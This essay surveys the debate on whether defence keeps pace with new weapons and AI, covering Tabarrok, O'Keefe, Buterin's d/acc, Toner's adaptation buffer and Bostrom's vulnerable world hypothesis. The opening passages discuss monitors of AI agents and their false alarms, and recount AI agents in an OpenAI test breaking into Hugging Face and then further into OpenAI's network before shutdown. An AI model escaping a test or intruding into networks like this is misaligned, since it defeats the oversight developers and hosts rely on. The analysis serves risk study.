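When harmful agents are rare, even an accurate automatic monitor can stop far more harmless agents than harmful ones. Suppose a monitor checks a million agents a day, of which ten are harmful, and it catches 99% of the harmful ones and wrongly stops 0.1% of the others. It would stop about ten harmful agents and 1,000 harmless ones each day, so only about 1% of its stops would be correct. Users might accept this if a stop meant a ten-minute pause while a second system checked the evidence, but they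 would soon switch the monitor off if a stop meant deleting the agent's work or disconnecting a hospital.

OpenAI has announced changes along these lines. It is building tools that let responders stop a whole class of tests at once, adding more monitoring, and using its own models to search continuously for weaknesses in its test environments. These changes would have made it easier to stop the agents after the alarm on 27 June, but the advice to let the test continue would have been the same unless someone had decided beforehand that such an alarm must stop the test. A developer with such a rule loses research time whenever the alarm is false, and its competitors may not have the same rule.

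A defender also normally has authority only over its own systems. Hugging Face locked the agents out, but only OpenAI could shut them down. It did so a week after the lockout, and in the meantime the agents broke further into OpenAI's network. A hostile group running agents on its own machines would not cooperate, so defenders would have to keep blocking the agents or persuade a hosting company or a government to disconnect the machines.

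## Whether defence catches up by itself, can be made to, or cannot

Ukraine built an effective defence against propeller drones in about 17 months, but the United States has worked on defences against long-range missiles for almost 70 years without finding a reliable one. Predicting how defenders will fare against a new weapon requires judging which case it will resemble. Maxwell Tabarrok, who writes about technological progress, expects defenders to catch up by themselves. Vitalik Buterin thinks they can catch up if people deliberately build protective technology first. The philosopher Nick Bostrom warns that some inventions may allow no defence, and that only a far more closely policed world could survive them.

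### Six centuries of war deaths

Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, relies mainly on a graph of deaths in war per head of population from 1400 to 2013. The rate varies widely from year to year but shows almost no long-run trend, even though armies went from swords and horses to tanks and air strikes. His other main example is computing, which has become about ten million times cheaper since the 1970s. Criminals now have computing power that nobody then could have imagined, yet viruses and ransomware do not threaten a large share of the internet economy. He concludes that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance has to explain why so many earlier technologies did not.

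He suggests two reasons for this stability. One is that attackers also need defences. An invader has to hold the land it takes, and a hacker has to protect his own machines, so a technology that makes attack easier creates problems for attackers too.

The other argument, from a later post, is that defenders switch to a different protection when the old one fails. Tabarrok compares them to a plastics maker that, when oil rises from $100 to $200, buys $150 of vegetable oil instead. In the same way, a new weapon costs the defender no more than the cheapest protection that works against it. If $10,000 of drones can sink a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will buy any effective protection that costs less than the carriers it would otherwise lose. His historical example is the protection of American presidents. When accurate rifles let assassins shoot from half a kilometre away, the Secret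 Service responded with armoured cars and bulletproof glass.

The example supports him, but it also shows how adaptation can go wrong. Accurate rifles were common long before a gunman shot President Kennedy in an open car in 1963, but the Secret Service armoured the car and gave it a fixed roof only afterwards. In July 2024 a gunman on a roof wounded Donald Trump, then a candidate, and killed a man in the audience, who had no such protection. A country can survive a president's death and learn from it, but it could not learn in the same way from an attack that destroyed it.

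Substitution also requires an alternative protection that works. If none works at any price, the defender can lose everything the attack threatens, so Tabarrok's limit is not reassuring.

### What the war deaths do not measure

O'Keefe, in *Thoughts on “The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes”*, argues that war deaths are a poor measure of the balance. The balance depends on who is fighting whom and over what. The theory predicts more wars when offence has the advantage and longer wars when defence does, so either could produce the same number of deaths. War deaths spiked in the First World War even though defence was strong on the Western Front. O'Keefe suggests looking at territory instead, because strong offence should let large states absorb small ones. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now hold about 30% of the world's land, whereas the four most powerful groups of 100,000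 years ago almost certainly held less than 1%.

Even if offence and defence balance on average, a temporary advantage can also do permanent harm. Societies have often used a brief advantage to conquer or wipe out others, and the victims did not recover when the balance later shifted back. O'Keefe thinks the same could happen to humanity if a hostile AI gained a temporary advantage. Such an AI might not need protection from its own weapons, because machines can, for example, operate without breathable air. Tabarrok's point that attackers are also defenders therefore fails for some attackers, including people who are willing to die.

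O'Keefe adds that the worst wars have become deadlier. No conflict on the graph killed more than 100 people per 100,000 before 1600, but several have done so in each century since. One reader suggested instead that wars now involve more of the world at once. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5% of the population but hardly affected the world total. If ten equal regions each fight a war that kills 4% of their people, the world loses 4% of its population in one decade when the wars coincide, but only 0.4% per decade when they are spread over ten. The reader may be right, but when disasters happen all at once, fewer places are left that can send help.

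Readers of *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes* on LessWrong raised further problems. The graph has a logarithmic scale, which makes enormous swings look modest. Death rates may depend less on weapons than on how many losses a population will accept before giving up. The graph is also subject to survivorship bias, because nobody would be around to draw it if civilisation had collapsed.

They also disputed the claim about computers. In the Second World War, teams of brilliant people could break an enemy's codes. Today anyone can download free encryption that probably no government can break directly. This is a large shift towards defence, and online shopping depends on it. Without such encryption, people would have put far less of value online, and the share they lost to criminals might have looked just as small. Losses can also stay stable while the cost of defence rises. By Tabarrok's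 own figures, the US military's spending on computer security grew by about 4% a year from 1980 to 2020, which would be an almost fivefold increase.

Nuclear weapons are the clearest exception. As one of O'Keefe's readers pointed out, we already have the means to ruin the planet for civilisation, and the defence so far has been to persuade people not to use them. War deaths have still been fairly low since 1945, so the graph can look reassuring even while nobody can block the most destructive attack. A graph of wars also doesn't show what one person can do. A soldier with a musket could fire about three shots a minute, while the gunman who killed 60 people in Las Vegas in 2017 fired more than 1,000 in about ten minutes.

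Tabarrok's evidence therefore supports a narrower conclusion than his title. Defenders with money and time usually find a way to counter a weapon that does limited damage. The record contains no weapon that thousands of people could build and that could destroy a civilisation, so it can't show what would happen if one existed.

### Building the defences first

Buterin calls his programme d/acc, for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". In *d/acc* (2025), he asks whether a technology helps people protect themselves more than it helps them attack, and whether it spreads power or concentrates it. He sorts defences into four fields.

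| Field | The danger | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Violence, or the loss of essential supplies | Solar panels and batteries that work without the grid |
| Biological | Disease | Air filters, wastewater monitoring, vaccines that any hospital could make |
| Cyber | Attacks where everyone can agree who the attacker is | Mathematically verified software, secure chips |
| Information | Deception, where people often disagree about who the attacker is | Community Notes, which lets users of X add corrections to posts |

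Buterin thinks free and decentralised societies do best when defence is easy. When it is hard, people either fight until the strongest among them rules or accept a protector who then stays in power. He also distrusts safety plans that depend on a central authority, because the authority may cause the harm. He gives two examples from COVID-19. State-funded virus research may have started the pandemic, though this remains disputed, and the World Health Organization was slow to accept that the virus spreads through the air.

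A defence that nobody controls can be hard to sell, so Buterin has spent much effort on ways to pay for it. One is quadratic funding, in which a project's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

total = (√*c*₁ + √*c*₂ + …)²

If a hundred people give $1 each, the project receives $10,000, most of it from a matching fund, whereas a single $100 donation brings it only $100. The formula rewards projects that many people value, but Buterin accepts that it can become a popularity contest. Obscure software that thousands of programs rely on may get nothing. In his newer method, deep funding, jurors answer small questions, such as which of two components contributed more to a given program. AI models then estimate the contributions of all the other components, and funders use the mix of models that best matches the jurors' answers.

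By January 2025 Buterin could cite work on open-source vaccines, wider use of Community Notes and some government identity schemes that let people prove a fact about themselves without revealing the rest. Much more money for defence has followed, mostly from big companies. Red Hat and IBM announced $5 billion for open-source security in 2026, and OpenAI has a biodefence programme. Protection against traffic floods is free largely because a few firms run huge networks. Defensive acceleration has therefore advanced further than decentralisation, and in some fields the cheapest defence is centralised.

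The criticism Buterin found most compelling is that superintelligent AI may be only a few years away, so there may not be time to build these defences, and governments would also have to slow the dangerous technology. He would begin with legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. If owners were similarly liable when their devices are used to flood a network with traffic, the owner of a hijacked camera would have a reason to replace it.

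If liability were not enough, he would support a means of cutting the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies renewed their approval every week. The approval would cover every chip or none, so nobody could exempt a particular company or army. But this would still give a few bodies great power, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of his programme. He regards both measures as temporary, since he thinks whatever needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years.

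### Why a better wall can invite a different attack

Buterin's approach requires people to know which technologies are protective. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, argue that AI is usually not inherently protective or harmful. Software that recognises unusual patterns can detect an intruder or help one avoid detection. They list six things that determine whether a system mainly harms or protects society: what it can do, who can use it, how easily people can modify it, how it spreads, what safeguards it has, and the society around it. Several of these are decisions about release, not features of the technology. For example, whether a bug-finding model serves as a defence or a weapon can depend on whether maintainers or criminals get it first.

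The July 2026 essay *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1*, which argues for vaccines over regulating DNA synthesisers, also criticises defensive acceleration. Its objection is that there is no single balance for a technology to shift. It uses Glaser and Kaufmann's measure, in which a high ratio favours defence, and points out that every pair of rivals has two balances, one for each direction of attack.

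Suppose Countryland wants half of Nationplace's territory, and must spend $3 for every $1 that Nationplace spends on defence. The balance is 3:1. If Nationplace attacks Countryland instead, it spends $1 for every $6 of defence, so the balance is 1:6. The essay multiplies the two to get a *compound balance*:

3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2

A result below 1 means that both countries get better value from attacking than from defending. For each dollar its rival spends, Countryland needs $3 to attack or $6 to defend, while Nationplace needs about 17 cents to attack or 33 cents to defend. Attacking therefore costs each country half as much as defending. Countryland has to outspend Nationplace either way, but it still has more reason to strike than to wait.

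Countryland could build a wall that changes a balance of 1:6 to 1:1. The compound balance would then be 3:1, and both countries would do better to defend. But a third country, Stateground, has a contagious biological weapon that it has not used against Countryland because the disease could spread back to its own people. The wall would remove much of that danger. If the compound balance between Countryland and Stateground becomes 1:50, the geometric mean of the balances in the two conflicts is √(3 × 1/50), or about 1:4, which favours offence.

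According to the essay, nobody knows how best to combine balances, and an average could easily mislead. Ten conflicts at 3:1 and one at 1:50 have a geometric mean of about 1.9:1, which seems to favour defence, but the one at 1:50 could still destroy Countryland. The weakest pair therefore matters more than the average when harm can be ruinous.

The figures are invented, but real defences can have a similar effect. A missile shield can provoke a rival, and a state that secretly vaccinated its own people could release a disease more safely. The danger comes from defences that protect one side and leave others exposed. Cleaner air or a published software patch protects everyone who adopts it and gives no country a new reason to attack.

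The critique is also strongest for rivalries between states, where either side may strike first. By its own account, a lone bioterrorist is always the attacker, and defensive technology is more promising there. Most of the critique does not undermine Buterin's plan when the attackers are many and small, as in the original claim.

### Using the time before a capability spreads

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues for preparing society instead of relying only on controls over AI. It defines adaptation as reducing the harm expected from a given capability at a given level of spread. Controls block useful applications along with harmful ones, and they become less practical as more developers can build advanced models.

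Toner points out in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the best AI models become more expensive to build, but the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly. A rule that limits who can build the most powerful system may therefore keep working, while a rule to keep a particular dangerous ability from everyone becomes harder to enforce every year. Toner compares this to a world where a bomb needs less and less uranium. Inspectors could begin with enrichment plants, but would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

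She calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". To estimate roughly how long it might last, suppose the first model with a dangerous capability costs $100 million to train, and the buffer ends when an attacker can afford to train an equally capable one.

| What the attacker can spend | If the cost falls threefold a year | If it falls tenfold a year |
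|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| $100,000 | 6.3 years | 3 years |
| $10,000 | 8.4 years | 4 years |

These figures are upper limits, because attackers don't have to train a model themselves. The buffer ends as soon as somebody publishes an equally capable model. If open-weight models are only about three months behind the most capable models, as Epoch AI estimated in October 2025, defenders may have months rather than years.

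Toner would lengthen the buffer by forecasting dangerous abilities earlier and delaying their open release. One way to use the time is to give defenders early access to these abilities. Other ways need no AI, such as stockpiling protective equipment, training the staff of power and water companies, and planning how to recover from a large attack.

Whether a buffer is long enough depends on how fast institutions act. Toner thought a buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had said in February 2025 that its models were close to being able to do this. The American rules on DNA screening will not take full effect until 32 months after that statement, even though screening is among the quicker measures because the technology already exists.

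Toner thinks her approach could fail if AI advances very fast, if several dangers arrive together, or if a new technique suddenly makes models already in circulation more dangerous. She also limits it to misuse by people, and is much less confident that societies could adapt to AI systems that are themselves hostile and more capable than humans.

### An invention with no defence

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

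Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a piece of metal, some glass and a battery.

In Bostrom's thought experiment, where nuclear weapons can be made from common materials such as glass and batteries, Szilard could not have kept the discovery secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stop publishing, he would have had to tell them why. A government could have closed physics departments, but that would have made people curious, and scientists abroad would have found the same thing. Officials could not have confiscated all the glass and batteries. In the optimistic version, many cities are destroyed, people abandon the rest, and the authorities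 execute anyone they find with the forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, society breaks up into factions that fight with nuclear weapons.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world moves far enough away from three present conditions:

- States cannot watch their people closely enough to stop nearly every serious crime before it happens.
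- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital interests conflict.
- People have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall in world output of more than half that lasts over ten years. He argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true. He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could make the world vulnerable.

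| Bostrom's example | What goes wrong | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| "Easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction. | Policing that stops them beforehand, in every country |
| "Safe first strike" | Powerful states gain by attacking first. | A global authority that can restrain states |
| "Worse global warming" | Millions of people each gain from doing a little damage. | Enforceable rules that all states adopt |
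| "Surprising strangelets" | An experiment that seemed safe destroys the planet. | More caution before anyone tries it |

How easy a weapon must be to make before it threatens civilisation depends on how much each use destroys. If five people had to work for a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same work produced a pathogen that could kill billions, Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably be destroyed within a few years.

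He doubts that reducing the number of people who want destruction would help much, and estimates that halving it would cut the risk from an "easy nukes" technology by only 5% or 10%. He reasons that nobody knows how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation, and that each order of magnitude is about equally likely. Halving a number reduces it by 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the possible numbers of attackers span five orders of magnitude, halving removes 0.3/5, or 6%, of the risk.

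By the same calculation, a defence that stops half of the attacks would remove 6% of the risk, one that stops 99% would remove 40%, and one that stops 99.9% would remove 60%. On Bostrom's assumptions, modest defences do little against a technology of this kind, while defences that reduce attacks a hundredfold are very valuable even though far from perfect.

Bostrom proposed in 2002 that society should speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones, an idea close to Buterin's. He still supports it, along with background checks in laboratories and better monitoring of disease. But he thinks that if destruction remains easier than protection even after both kinds of technology have fully matured, this approach only delays the danger.

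### Policing the whole world

Bostrom describes a "freedom tag" that everyone wears around the neck to illustrate what prevention might require. Its cameras and microphones record continuously, AI flags suspicious activity, and officers review what is flagged and can send the police. The system would cost $140 per person per year, or about $1.1 trillion for eight billion people, which Bostrom puts at less than 1% of world output. He does not say whether the world should build it.

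Universal surveillance may be least adequate against the weapons that seem to justify it. Like any countermeasure, it has a leak-through rate. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual, which would be at least 8,000 people worldwide. If the system stopped 99.9% of them, eight would still succeed. Civilisation would survive the terrible loss of eight cities to bombs, but the system would have failed if the weapon were a pathogen that needs only one release. To reduce the chance of any success to 1%, it could miss only about one attacker in 800,000.

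It would also punish innocent people. Bostrom suggests that after the loss of a few cities, the public might support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. With 8,000 plotters, that would mean 800,000 innocent prisoners.

Rulers could turn the same system against their opponents. Bostrom acknowledges that it could protect dictators from rebellion, and that a world government captured by a bad ideology might never let anyone try a different one. He suggests requiring several independent bodies to approve each use of the data. Buterin rejects the freedom tag because the people in charge may be the source of the danger. He also expects governments to exempt their armed forces from safety rules, even though he thinks militaries are the most likely to cause an AI disaster.

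It is also doubtful whether governments could limit the spread of such weapons. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons took a treaty, an inspection agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. Those limits were at least partly enforceable because nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium. A weapon made from glass and batteries has no such bottleneck, so inspectors would have to watch everyone instead of a few factories. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

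Bostrom argues that waiting for clear evidence may leave no time to act on it. A scientist could publish a dangerous discovery one week and a blogger could explain how to use it the next, while a reliable surveillance system would take years to build. He proposes that states could build one in advance and leave it mostly unused, but the next government could still switch it on. The argument about timing also applies to air filters, germicidal lamps and respirators, because they take years to install too, and a dictator would have no use for them.

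### The facts in dispute

Much of the disagreement is about values, especially how much freedom people should give up for safety, but the positions also depend on different beliefs about facts.

| Question | Tabarrok | Buterin and Toner | Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does every weapon have a workable countermeasure? | Nearly always, because defenders find substitutes | Often, if somebody pays for it | Perhaps not, even with mature technology |
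| Will it arrive in time? | Investment follows the threat | Only if work starts before the weapon spreads | Possibly not, because the warning could last only days |
| How much could one attacker destroy? | Probably no more than in the past | Enough to cause a catastrophe | Possibly all of civilisation |
| Can a central authority prevent attacks safely? | His argument does not need one | Buterin thinks it may cause the disaster itself, and Toner thinks strict controls would fail | Perhaps, at a serious risk of tyranny |

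The historical record can't show whether every weapon has a countermeasure, because a weapon without one might have left nobody to record it. Engineers can make progress on the question for particular weapons. For instance, a trial that measured how far germicidal lamps reduce infection would give more evidence about defence against pathogens than six centuries of data on war deaths.

Time is easier to measure, since researchers can compare how long a dangerous ability takes to reach open-weight models with how long hospitals, software maintainers and governments take to prepare for it. They can also repeat the 2025 laboratory trial of novices with newer models and more participants, to help show how many people could use such an ability.

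The size of the apocalyptic residual is much harder to establish. Most people who would like to cause mass death have never had the means, so there are few attempts to count. What has happened so far is compatible with estimates of both one person in a million and one in a billion. If ten million people could make a ruinous weapon, the first estimate implies about ten attackers and the second a 1% chance of one.
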